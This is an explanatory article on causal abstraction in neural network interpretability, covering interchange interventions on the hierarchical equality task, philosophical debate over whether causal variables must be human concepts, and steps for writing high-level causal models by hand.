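# Causal variables in neural networks: whether they must be human concepts, and how high-level causal models are written by hand

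## What are causal variables and high-level causal models?

Interpretability research tries to explain why a neural network produces the outputs it does. Many interpretability researchers look for causal variables, which are quantities inside the network whose values affect its behaviour, and describe how these variables depend on one another. The description is usually a high-level causal model, a small set of variables and rules that a researcher writes down as a proposed summary of how the network does some task.

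### Networks as causal models

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers, its activations, and a single position in the list is a neuron. To get from one layer to the next, the network multiplies the list by a table of numbers (the weights), adds a further list of numbers (the biases), and passes the result through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. In symbols:

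next layer = ReLU(previous layer × weights + biases)

A network's weights and biases stay fixed after training, while its activations change from input to input. Most searches for causal variables therefore start with the activations.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a set of mechanisms, one per variable. A mechanism is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of certain other variables, called its parents. Running the model means fixing the inputs, then computing each remaining variable after its parents have values.

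A neural network fits this definition. Each neuron is a variable whose values are real numbers, its parents are neurons in the previous layer, and its mechanism is a weighted sum followed by ReLU. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024), a survey of causal work on neural networks, treats the network's whole computation graph as one large causal graph from input to output. Under this reading, the network is the low-level model.

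The reading is causal because we can intervene on its variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a constant, so its parents no longer influence it and everything downstream follows from the new value. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, describe the philosophical view behind this, called interventionism. On this view, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while every other variable stays fixed. A causal variable is therefore a quantity that can change what happens downstream when someone sets it to another value.

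A network must use the information in a causal variable, which is a stricter condition than the variable carrying information. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. An observer with good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but nothing in the pond uses that information. Similarly, an observer may be able to decode a fact from a network's activations even though the rest of the network computes its answer without it.

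### What the low-level model leaves out

In most sciences, the fine-grained causal facts are hard to get. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) contrasts weather and brains, whose true low-level model researchers cannot access, with neural networks, whose low-level model they know perfectly. Anyone who has a network's weights can record every activation, change any of them to any value, and run the network again, limited only by computing power. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask what would remain to explain if neuroscientists had that sort of access to a brain. Many authors have answered that most of the explaining would still be left to do.

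Millière and Buckner point out that a language model has a complete mathematical description as one enormous composite function, but that this description alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab calls this something of a paradox and lists questions the description doesn't answer: whether the model is robust to a specific kind of input, whether it treats all groups fairly, and whether it is safe to deploy. Someone can follow every multiplication for one input and get the right output, yet have no idea what a slightly different input would produce without redoing all the multiplications.

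Small networks have this problem too, though size makes it worse. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer network on a puzzle about matching objects. The smallest version they report has 16 neurons in a layer, so two such layers, fully connected, have 256 weights between them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) say in *Causal Abstraction* that inspecting the weights gives no insight into whether the network solves the puzzle in the obvious way.

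Researchers therefore look for a smaller model. Mueller and colleagues describe the aim as building abstractions that capture only the most important nodes of the full graph and/or abstractions in which people can interpret each node. An abstraction can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other.

### The hierarchical equality task

The puzzle in question is the hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects in two pairs. The answer is yes if the pairs are alike in being "same" or "different", that is, if both pairs match or neither does. Otherwise it is no. With shapes for objects:

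- triangle, triangle, square, square: yes, since both pairs match.
- triangle, square, square, pentagon: yes, since neither pair matches.
- triangle, square, pentagon, pentagon: no.

The psychologist David Premack introduced a version of it in 1983, and psychologists have used it since as a test of abstract thought because it requires comparing two relations rather than two things. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that humans and chimpanzees succeed, while other primates and pigeons have not shown success. Two-year-old children can do it, but like the chimpanzees, they need explicit symbols. The network that Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained gets every answer right, including on objects absent from its training data, although some researchers had argued that neural networks could never generalise properly on tasks of this kind.

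The obvious solution is to check whether the first pair matches, check whether the second pair matches, and then check whether those two results agree. As a causal model, this solution has seven variables.

| Variable | Possible values | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | triangle, square, pentagon | none; these are the inputs |
| B1 (first pair same) | 1 or 0 | 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0 |
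| B2 (second pair same) | 1 or 0 | 1 if A3 = A4, otherwise 0 |
| C (the answer) | 1 for yes, 0 for no | 1 if B1 = B2, otherwise 0 |

The model's strongest assumption is that C has no parents other than B1 and B2. Once those two have their values, the shapes can make no further difference to the answer.

For the input triangle, triangle, square, square, B1 is 1 because A1 equals A2, and B2 is 1 because A3 equals A4. C is 1 because B1 equals B2.

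If we set B1 to 0 by hand and change nothing else, A1 and A2 are still both triangles, but B1 no longer depends on them. B2 is still 1, so C compares 0 with 1 and becomes 0. The answer has changed without any change to the shapes, which is what it means for B1 to be a causal variable in this model.

### An interchange intervention on paper

In the example above the new value of B1 came from whoever was doing the intervening. In an interchange intervention it comes from a second input. One input is the base, on which the model runs. The other is the source, which supplies the value for the variable. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues use this pair:

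- base: triangle, triangle, triangle, square
- source: square, triangle, triangle, triangle

The model first runs on the base and source inputs separately. It then runs on the base input again, with B1 fixed to its value from the source run.

| Run | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base, with B1 from the source | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The final 1 is the counterfactual label, the output that the high-level model predicts after the swap. Both inputs give the answer no when the model runs on them normally, but the swap changes the answer to yes. The prediction is fairly demanding because copying the source's answer would give no.

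The model also predicts when a swap will have no effect. If the base stays the same and the source is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, the source's first pair matches. B1 is therefore 1 in both runs, and swapping it leaves C at 0. Whether the matching shapes are pentagons or triangles makes no difference, because B1 records only whether the pair matches.

On paper the source input looks like an unnecessary detour, since writing a 0 into B1 has the same effect. It earns its place in a real network, where nobody knows in advance which activations stand for "different". The source run provides them: run the network on an input whose first pair differs, record the activations, and paste them into the base run. It also guarantees that the pasted numbers are ones the network really does produce on some input. (Researchers also call the operation activation patching.)

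### When the small model is an abstraction of the network

Suppose a researcher suspects that a group of neurons plays the role of B1. She can test this by performing the same swap in both models. In the high-level model, the swap produces the output "yes". In the network, she copies the group's activations from the source run into the base run, lets the later layers compute as usual, and reads the output. If it is also "yes", she has one piece of evidence that the group plays that role.

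The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if it correctly predicts the network's answer for every choice of base and source inputs, whether she swaps B1, B2, or both. It leaves out nearly everything about the network except what is needed to make those predictions correctly.

A toy network shows how this can happen. It follows the pattern of the networks that Geiger, Harding and Icard, and *Causal Abstraction* before them, construct by hand. Drop the pentagon, and code a triangle as 1 and a square as 0, so that the input is four numbers x1 to x4. The first layer has four neurons:

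- n1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and n2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- n3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and n4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

If the first pair matches, n1 and n2 are both 0. If it differs, one of them is 1. Which one depends on whether the triangle or the square comes first, and B1 ignores that distinction. So n1 and n2 together correspond to B1, and n3 and n4 to B2. Write d1 for n1 + n2 and d2 for n3 + n4. The remaining layers compute

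|d1 − d2| − 0.99 × d1 − 0.99 × d2

and the network's answer is yes when the result is zero or less. If both pairs match, the result is 0. If both differ, it is −1.98. If only one differs, it is 0.01, which means no.

We can now repeat the swap from the table. On the base input (1, 1, 1, 0), the four neurons are 0, 0, 1, 0 and the result is 0.01. On the source input (0, 1, 1, 1), they are 0, 1, 0, 0 and the result is also 0.01. Copying n1 and n2 from the source into the base changes the neurons to 0, 1, 1, 0 and the result to −1.98. The answer changes from no to yes, as the high-level model predicted.

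One swap proves little, but with so few shapes, every swap can be tested. The hand-built network in *Causal Abstraction* takes four shapes as input, each one of three kinds, so there are 81 possible inputs. There are 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one variable, and 531,441 for swapping both from separate sources. Geiger and colleagues provide code that confirms the network and the algorithm agree in every case.

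Training tends to spread a variable over many neurons that also have other functions, so researchers search for a re-description of the activations that isolates the variable. On complex tasks the match is seldom perfect, so they also count how many swaps give the result the high-level model predicts.

### Where B1 and B2 come from

Other high-level models solve the task as well as the one with B1 and B2, even though the task is practically defined in terms of those variables. Geiger and colleagues tested two alternatives alongside the standard model on the trained network. One keeps B1, drops B2, and leaves the second comparison to the final step. The other has a single intermediate variable that stores which object came first, and leaves every comparison to the end. All three models give the right answer on every input and differ only in what they predict under intervention.

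Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, make a similar observation about a logic task. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 small to evaluate a formula of the form "(p and q) or r". The formula "(p or r) and (q or r)" always has the same truth value, but computing it involves different intermediate quantities. Because the training data contained only inputs and correct outputs, the model could compute the answer by either route.

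So someone had to propose B1 and B2, and in this case the proposal came from psychologists' ideas about how a person would do the task. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that. It requires that matching interventions have matching effects, and a variable that no human language has a word for could satisfy it as well as "the first pair is the same" does. Must B1 and B2 be things that people understand, or is it enough that they have the right effects? And does a researcher write them down beforehand, or does a procedure search the network for them without a list of concepts?

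## Does a causal explanation need variables that people understand?

Most interpretability researchers say they are looking for variables that people can understand, such as B1 ("the first pair matches"). Whether they should insist on such variables depends partly on what they mean by "interpretable", which refers to at least three different properties in the literature.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

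A variable may match a concept that people already have, as B1 does. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) gives this meaning a semi-formal definition, in which an interpretation is a partial mapping from a model's variables to "human-friendly" terms. For example, a variable in an image model might map to "brightness", with the value 0 mapping to "dark" and 1 to "bright". Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) similarly define interpretability as alignment between a machine's representations and a human observer's concepts.

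A variable may instead be one that people have no word for yet but could learn. In the toy network with triangles and squares, the neuron n1 is 1 when the first shape is a triangle and the second is a square, and 0 otherwise. English has no word for that, but one sentence is enough to teach it. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition of interpretability that covers such cases. A function is interpretable to a user if running it and translating the output into the user's terms always gives the same answer as translating the inputs and letting the user work out the answer. Barbiero and colleagues point out that any function is interpretable in principle on this definition, though not every user will find it easy. So if people have unlimited time to learn, requiring variables to be learnable excludes nothing. To exclude anything,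 the requirement must specify who the user is and how much effort is reasonable.

Finally, a variable may have a clear causal role but no name. Suppose a researcher finds that raising a direction in a network's activations changes the answer from no to yes, but she doesn't know what in the input the direction tracks. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do the task, and the state could misrepresent the property. The researcher knows that the network uses the direction, but not what information it carries. If she later found out which inputs raise it, she would know its whole role, and it would be hard to say what she still had to learn. But this is true only if she can state the role more briefly than by listing every input, because a role that takes a million lines to write down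 may be too long for anyone to understand, even if it is perfectly regular.

A variable is intelligible if people have a concept for it or could learn one. It is causally effective if manipulating it changes the network's behaviour in a regular way. Many variables are both, and the dispute is over whether an explanation may rely on variables that are causally effective but not intelligible.

### The argument that explanations need intelligible variables

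The argument has three premises:

1. The purpose of an explanation is to give someone understanding.
2. To understand something through an explanation, a person has to grasp the explanation.
3. Nobody can grasp an explanation whose variables they cannot understand.

If all three are true, an explanation in unintelligible variables fails at what explanations are for.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, support the first two. They describe a scientific explanation as an answer to a "why" question and explanations in general as a means of understanding. They also connect understanding with compression, since someone who understands a set of observations can describe it briefly and predict more of it. But a zip file is also a compressed description, and it doesn't obviously give anyone more understanding than the original.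 A good explanation therefore has to compress the observations in a way that people can use.

The usual evidence for the third premise is that the network's weights describe it completely but explain very little. This is good evidence that an explanation needs few variables, but weaker evidence that it needs familiar ones. The arithmetic of a single neuron is easy, and a reader can understand all four neurons in the first layer of the toy network. Large networks are hard to understand at least as much because they have many variables as because those variables are unfamiliar.

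The premise is also ambiguous between the first two meanings of "interpretable". If it means that people can only grasp an explanation when they already have concepts for its variables, it is false, because science teaches people new variables all the time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the variables inside a network with subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could discover them. If the premise means only that people must be able to learn the variables, it is plausible, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A model could then use variables that nobody has heard of, as long as people could learn them.

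The first premise depends on an older disagreement in the philosophy of science about what an explanation is. The ontic view holds that an event's explanation is the mechanism that produced it, whether or not anyone has described that mechanism. The epistemic view holds that an explanation is a description or argument that makes the event understandable to somebody. The first premise is true almost by definition on the epistemic view, but it is false on the ontic view, because hearts pumped blood by the same mechanism before anyone understood it.

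Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that are "model-level", "ontic", "causal-mechanistic" and "falsifiable". They hold that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the computations it performs over the representations it has learned. A researcher's account is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations, whether or not people can understand it. A separate conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is that humans can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if this conjecture is false. On their account, an explanation could exist that nobody understands, but the research programme would have failed to deliver it. It is sensible to separate whether an explanation exists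 from whether people can understand it, but the ontic view doesn't make the conjecture more likely to be true.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021) make a similar distinction in different terms. They argue that the familiar philosophical accounts of explanation apply to neural networks as well as to anything else, and that a person interprets an explanation by turning it into one that is easier to understand. A network can therefore have an explanation that nobody has interpreted yet.

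### The argument that causal effects are enough

Interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward set out at length in 2003, requires less than the three premises do. As Geiger, Harding and Icard summarise it, explaining an outcome means identifying what made a difference to it, answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and making some control possible, at least in principle. None of this requires anyone to have a concept for the variables involved.

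The formal theory likewise does not refer to people. The definitions in *Causal Abstraction* use only variables, their values, mechanisms and interventions. Renaming B1 "V17" and deleting the note saying what it stands for would not change the counterfactual label of any pair of base and source inputs, so every test of whether the network implements the model would give the same result. Tull and colleagues similarly point out that the neurons in their diagrams of AI models may mean nothing to us, so any interpretation has to be added to the formal structure.

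This argument succeeds for causation and for abstraction. It supports a conclusion about explanation only if an explanation is nothing more than a set of correct answers to what-if questions. Geiger, Harding and Icard, who are interventionists, come close to accepting this for one system doing one exactly specified task at one time, but they add that researchers are almost never in that situation. Researchers see a small sample of behaviour and want to know what the system will do on other inputs or after more training, and they often can't say exactly what the task includes. For these purposes, the fact that a network truly implements an algorithm may explain little. A good explanation is compact, predicts what happens in new circumstances, and suits the goals and limitations of the people using it.

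They illustrate this with a child who has solved the equality task when one pair consists of shapes and the other of faces. If she does it by computing B1 and B2, we should expect her to succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. She only has to treat "up" and "down" as values of the inputs to B2, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. If she fails, we should conclude that B2 never stood for sameness in general.

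The example shows why "same" is a useful concept for the explanation, but it doesn't show that "same" is useful because it is a human concept. An unnamed variable from which we could learn as much about the arrows would work as well. The example does show that having the right effects on one fixed set of inputs is not enough.

### What interpretability researchers ask for

Most published positions lie between the two arguments. Geiger and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as a field that provides "intelligible algorithms that are faithful simplifications" of a network's low-level details. Their theory deals only with faithfulness, though intelligibility is also part of the aim. They focus on faithfulness because, for many tasks, it is easy to devise a simple algorithm in human concepts but hard to tell whether the network does anything similar. Without a way to tell, the algorithm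 could be a just-so story. The person who writes the algorithm is responsible for making it intelligible, and the theory provides a way to check whether it is faithful.

Mueller and colleagues treat human-interpretability as something to weigh against other goals. They want abstractions that keep the important variables "and/or" ones that people can interpret, and they recommend searching for new kinds of variable that better balance human-interpretability against the amount of computation needed. Single neurons are easy to search over, but the features people can interpret often lie in directions that combine many neurons, and finding those directions takes extra tools.

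Mueller and colleagues also describe a language model that refuses a user's request. The refusal might depend on a concept of toxicity, or on something that merely tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of particular demographic groups. A model that relies on the concept of toxicity is much more likely to behave safely on new requests. Both variables are intelligible, so we can find out which one the model uses only by intervening on it.

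Sharkey and colleagues (2025) contrast concept-based interpretability with reverse engineering. In the first, researchers start with a concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it. In the second, they start with the network's parts and try to work out what each one does. Researchers who start with a list of concepts will find only variables that someone already has a concept for, even if they think a causal explanation doesn't need such variables. Those who start with the parts may find a variable that has a clear effect but no name, and they then have to decide whether to count it as a result.

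### Total cholesterol

If variables don't have to be intelligible, some other constraint has to exclude useless ones. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that Woodward's (2003) version of interventionism has no effective constraint. It either gives no reason to prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones, or it recommends explanations that are too abstract.

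The equality task can illustrate both possibilities. The neurons make a difference to the answer just as B1 does, so difference-making alone gives us no reason to prefer B1 to the neurons. If we add a rule favouring variables that omit every detail irrelevant to the answer, the best variable records only whether the answer is yes. Our explanation would then be that the network answers yes because the input is one to which the answer is yes.

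A well-known medical example suggests a better constraint. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who have found that high cholesterol goes with heart disease and who recommend low-cholesterol diets. Unknown to them there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Total cholesterol is a function of the two. The figures are invented for the example:

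| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

A drug that sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium can move the risk of heart disease well below average or well above it. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 if the drug raises HDL and keeps LDL low, but 0.8 if it raises LDL and keeps HDL low. Spirtes and Scheines assume that 20 percent of the population has high HDL and 40 percent has high LDL, which gives an overall rate of about 48 percent. They call such a manipulation ambiguous, because the value of total cholesterol doesn't determine the levels of HDL and LDL, which affect the risk.

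Observing people who already have medium total cholesterol doesn't help, because their rate is about 61 percent, which isn't the rate for either drug. A randomised trial doesn't help either. It would measure only one of the possible effects and, as Spirtes and Scheines note, nothing in it would show that the result depended on how the drug worked.

Total cholesterol is an intelligible variable, since doctors measure it and patients know their own number. The example therefore shows that intelligibility is not sufficient for a good causal variable, but not that it is unnecessary. HDL and LDL, the better variables, are also intelligible now, but people had to learn them, and in the example nobody has heard of them yet.

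The example doesn't rule out high-level variables. In a second version, Spirtes and Scheines change the probabilities so that only the total matters: 0.1 when it is low, 0.3 when it is medium and 0.8 when it is high. Every way of setting the total to medium now gives the same probability, so the doctor doesn't need to know anything about HDL and LDL. The total would still be a bad variable for explaining another disease in the example, which depends on HDL alone. Whether a variable is good therefore depends on the effect being explained.

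*Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* attributes the problem to total cholesterol being unsuitable as a cause. It discusses a constraint that philosophers and practitioners have adopted in response, which is that interventions on a cause must be well defined. Causal abstraction includes a similar constraint. An Alignment Forum post, *But Where Do the Variables of My Causal Model Come From*, raises the cholesterol problem and summarises work by Rubenstein (2017) that answers it with a relation between causal models. In the version used for neural networks, several low-level interventions may count as the same high-level intervention, but they must all have the same high-level result.

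B1 meets this condition in the toy network, because either n1 or n2 can carry the value "different" and the network's answer is the same in both cases. A researcher could still repeat the mistake of the randomised trial. If the triangle came before the square in all her source inputs, she would write "different" into the network in only one of the two ways, and would not learn whether the other had the same effect.

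### The re-carved circuit

Unambiguous interventions are not enough to settle the choice of variables, because two sets of variables can carry exactly the same information and both have well-defined interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard construct an example by re-carving the model of the equality task. The inputs and the answer stay as they were, but new variables, D1 and D2, replace B1 and B2:

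- D1 is 1 if the first pair matches, otherwise 0.
- D2 is 1 if the two pairs are alike (both match or neither does), otherwise 0. Its parents are all four inputs.
- C, the answer, copies D2.

| First pair | Second pair | B1 | B2 | D1 | D2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| same | different | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| different | same | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| different | different | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

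Each pair of variables can be computed from the other, since B1 equals D1, and B2 is 1 exactly when D1 and D2 are equal. But the same intervention has different effects in the two models. On the input triangle, triangle, square, square, setting B1 to 0 changes the original model's answer from yes to no. In the re-carved model, setting D1 to 0 leaves the answer at yes, because D1 is not a parent of any other variable. D1 and B1 always have the same value when the models run normally, and "the first pair matches" describes both, yet only B1 is a cause of the answer.

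We can imitate the intervention on B1 in the re-carved model, though it takes more work. We set D1 to 0 and replace the mechanism of D2 with a rule that gives 1 if the second pair differs and 0 if it matches. With two squares in the second pair, D2 becomes 0 and the answer becomes no, as in the original. Each simple intervention on one model corresponds to some operation on the other. The correspondence is systematic enough that Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to say that the re-carved circuit implements the original algorithm, but they doubt that saying so explains much. If a child solved the task in the re-carved way, we might not want to explain her success by saying that she represents whether the two faces match.

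The redefined variables are as intelligible as the originals, since "the first pair matches" and "the pairs are alike" are both ordinary concepts. Intelligibility therefore gives us no reason to prefer B1 and B2, so the example doesn't show that causal variables must be human concepts. It also doesn't show that the choice of variables is arbitrary. If we allow only interventions that set a variable to a constant, the two circuits differ, and we can tell them apart by experiment. They become equivalent only if we also allow operations that rewrite mechanisms.

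For a trained network, it isn't obvious which operations to allow. Researchers have to allow some re-description of the activations, because training spreads variables over many neurons. But allowing every re-description is too permissive, because Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under modest assumptions, every network then implements every algorithm.

Another reason to prefer B1 and B2 is that a system that computes B2 separately can handle a new kind of object, such as arrows, by extending one comparison. The re-carved circuit has no variable for the result of the second comparison, so handling arrows would require a new version of the rule that takes all four inputs.

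### Green, grue and two particles

Eberhardt (2016) discusses the general form of this problem in *Green and grue causal variables*. The title refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds examined after the date. Grue looks artificial because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green".

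Causal systems can be redescribed in similar ways. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes starts with two particles on a line, each of which stays where it is until something moves it. The natural variables are the two positions, but we could equally well use the midpoint between the particles and the gap from the first to the second. Each description determines the other, and in both, each variable depends only on its own earlier value.

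If the particles are at 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4 and the gap is 4. Moving the first particle to 4 changes only one position, but it changes both the midpoint (to 5) and the gap (to 2). Reducing the gap to 2 while holding the midpoint at 4 changes both positions, to 3 and 5. An intervention on one variable in either description is therefore an intervention on two in the other. Spirtes stresses that whether an action counts as a manipulation of a given variable depends on which other variables are in the set. We therefore can't use the instruction "change one thing and hold the rest fixed" to choose the variables, because we need the variables before we can follow it.

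Eberhardt extends the result to linear structural equation models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. He then asks how much the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can help us choose between sets of variables.

For the particles, limits on how we can intervene help us choose variables. If we can only push one particle at a time, the positions are the better choice. If we only have a clamp that squeezes the particles together symmetrically, the gap between them is better. A researcher can intervene on a neural network without such limits, which makes networks convenient to study but removes one of the usual ways of choosing variables.

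Simplicity works better once there is an effect to explain. Suppose a bell rings when the first particle passes a mark. The bell has one cause if we describe the particles by their positions, but two if we describe them by their midpoint and gap. Now suppose instead that a string joins the particles and snaps when they are too far apart. The snap has one cause if we use the gap, but two if we use the positions. If there is both a bell and a string, the simplest set of variables is the first particle's position and the gap, which matches neither of the original descriptions.

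Requiring variables to be intelligible doesn't settle which ones to use for the particles, since people understand position, midpoint and gap. It does exclude grue. Goodman's own solution was to prefer predicates that people have already used successfully to make predictions, which is probably the closest this literature comes to requiring human concepts. But this rule only separates familiar variables from unfamiliar ones. It gives no answer when two familiar sets compete, and the wrong answer when an unfamiliar variable predicts better.

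### Criteria for choosing variables

Woodward has since proposed his own criteria for choosing variables, assuming that some choices are better than others for causal analysis. Interventions on the variables should have determinate effects. It should be possible to set each variable without thereby setting the others. The relationships between the variables should be stable, meaning they continue to hold when circumstances change. Other things being equal, models with fewer causal connections are better, as are variables that people can measure and manipulate.

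The criteria can conflict. The original model of the equality task has six arrows from parent to child, two into each of B1, B2 and C. The re-carved model has seven, but D1 does nothing in it, and deleting D1 leaves only five arrows, with four into D2 and one from D2 to the answer. A preference for few connections alone would therefore select a model whose only intermediate variable is the answer, which is the overshooting that Franklin-Hall complains about. Stability favours B1 and B2, because a model with two separate comparisons lets us predict what happens when the objects in one pair change. The criteria constrain the choice, but someone still has to decide how to weight them.

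Woodward argues that this does not make causal explanation relative to people, because aims such as explanation and prediction are broad and, once we have fixed the aim, the system itself determines which variables serve it. This seems mostly right. Two researchers who both want to know how a network will respond to arrows can disagree about which variables to use, and one of them will be mistaken. The criterion about measurement and manipulation does refer to people, but to what they can do with their instruments rather than to the concepts they have.

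*A Model Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* argues that scientists can often justify their variables by pointing to the limits of their available measurements, data, techniques and modelling frameworks. It calls this the "tyranny of availability". In research on neural networks, the limits on measurement largely disappear, but the limits on techniques and frameworks remain. Because of them, human concepts such as the psychologists' B1 and B2 influence the choice of variables, even though no definition gives them that role.

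## How do researchers write a high-level causal model by hand?

According to Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, researchers typically propose a high-level model from what they already know about the task, though some now try to automate this. "The network adds the way people do" is only a hunch. Turning it into a causal model usually involves these steps:

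1. Choose a task that the network does well, and fix the range of inputs.
2. Draft an algorithm that solves the task.
3. Choose the variables and the values each can take.
4. Write a mechanism for each variable.
5. Write rival models that solve the task in other ways.
6. Build pairs of inputs on which the rivals predict different outputs after a swap.
7. Compute the counterfactual label for each pair.

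The order is loose, because building the input pairs can reveal problems with the variables.

### Choosing a task and its inputs

A high-level model describes how a network does something, so the network has to be able to do it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, tested four language models on adding numbers of up to two digits. Llama-3.1 8B got 96 percent of the sums right, Gemma-2 2B got 65 percent, and Qwen-2.5 0.5B got 37 percent. GPT-2 Small got 0 percent, so there is no point in writing a high-level model of how it adds.

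Even Llama gets some sums wrong, and a high-level model that always gives the right answer can't reproduce those errors. Mueller and colleagues therefore discard every example in which the network gets the base input or any of the source inputs wrong. This makes the tests easier to interpret, but the high-level model then describes the network only on inputs it gets right. They mention explaining the failures as a possible extension.

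The researcher also has to specify the range of inputs. Huang and colleagues treat a task as a function of a few input variables and write a prompt template with a slot for each. One of their tasks is to decide whether an item's price falls between two amounts. The template has slots for the lower bound, the upper bound and the price, each filled with a number from 0 to 20. They treat the rest of the prompt as background because the correct answer doesn't depend on it.

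The network's answer may still depend on the template. When Huang and colleagues replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, the network's accuracy fell. So a high-level model that fits the network on one template may not fit it on another. For addition, Mueller and colleagues use six wordings of each question, which makes a result less likely to depend on any one of them.

### Where first drafts come from

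If a task has an exact rule, researchers can use that rule as a first draft of the model. In the price example, the answer is yes if the price is above the lower bound and below the upper bound. A programmer would write this as two comparisons joined by "and", and the result of each comparison is an obvious candidate for a variable. The rule is less useful for tasks that involve recalling facts. Huang and colleagues describe the rule for such a task as a look-up table, which pairs each input with an output and has no intermediate steps that could become variables.

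Researchers also choose variables based on how people do a task. The carry in addition comes from the method that schools teach, and B1 and B2 in the equality task come from psychology. These are reasonable guesses about how a network does the task, but training may not produce the method a person would use.

Earlier studies of the same network can narrow the search. One much-studied task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) identified the attention heads in GPT-2 Small that matter for this task. An attention head is a component that moves information from one word's position to another's. Mueller and colleagues look for their variables only in those heads. This saves much work, but any mistake in the earlier study carries over to the new one.

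Researchers can also begin with exploratory patching. They copy activations from one run into another before they have a hypothesis, to see which copies change the output. The results show where information travels and at which layers, but not what the information is, so researchers still have to propose the variables.

### Choosing variables, values and mechanisms

An algorithm described in words leaves open how finely to divide it into variables. Mueller and colleagues wrote a model for multiple-choice questions. One such question states that a box is brown and asks what colour it is, with the options A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (brown). Their model has three variables: the text of the question, the position of the correct option (a number from 1 to 4), and the letter that the network should output. The mechanism for the position is a look-up table from questions to positions,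 so the model doesn't describe how the network computes that brown is the fourth option.

They left this out on purpose, because they wanted to study how the network retrieves the letter once it has the position. If the model passes its tests, we learn that the network finds a position and then uses it to fetch a letter, but not how it reads the question. A researcher should say which part of the computation her model is meant to explain, because a model that is fine for one purpose can be useless for another.

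The researcher also chooses which values a variable can take. A carry can be 0 or 1, while the sum of two units digits can take nineteen values, from 0 to 18. A researcher who chooses the carry is claiming that 5 + 6 and 8 + 9 have the same effect on the tens digit. If swapping one for the other changes the tens digit, the variable is too coarse.

Mechanisms need more care than they seem to, because each one has to cover combinations of values that never occur when the model runs normally. For example, no ordinary sum has units digits of 6 and 7 and a carry of 0, but an interchange intervention can produce this combination, so the model must define an output for it. The natural rule is to keep the 3 from 6 + 7 = 13 and add nothing to the tens, but the school method doesn't strictly specify this.

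### A worked example: carrying the one

This example is only an illustration, not a finding about any network, since networks may add in quite different ways. The base input is 36 + 47, with sum 83, and the source input is 52 + 13, with sum 65.

Write T1 and U1 for the tens and units digits of the first number, and T2 and U2 for those of the second. One model uses a carry variable, K:

- K = 1 if U1 + U2 is 10 or more, otherwise 0
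- answer = 10 × (T1 + T2 + K) + the last digit of (U1 + U2)

A rival uses the sum of the units, S:

- S = U1 + U2
- answer = 10 × (T1 + T2) + S

Both models get every sum right, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart. Their answers differ when we replace a variable's value in the base run with its value from the source run. On the base input, K is 1 and S is 13. On the source input, K is 0 and S is 5. Fixing K to 0 in the base run gives 10 × (3 + 4 + 0) + 3 = 73. Fixing S to 5 gives 10 × (3 + 4) + 5 = 75. If the part of the network we swap plays no role in the addition, the answer stays at 83.

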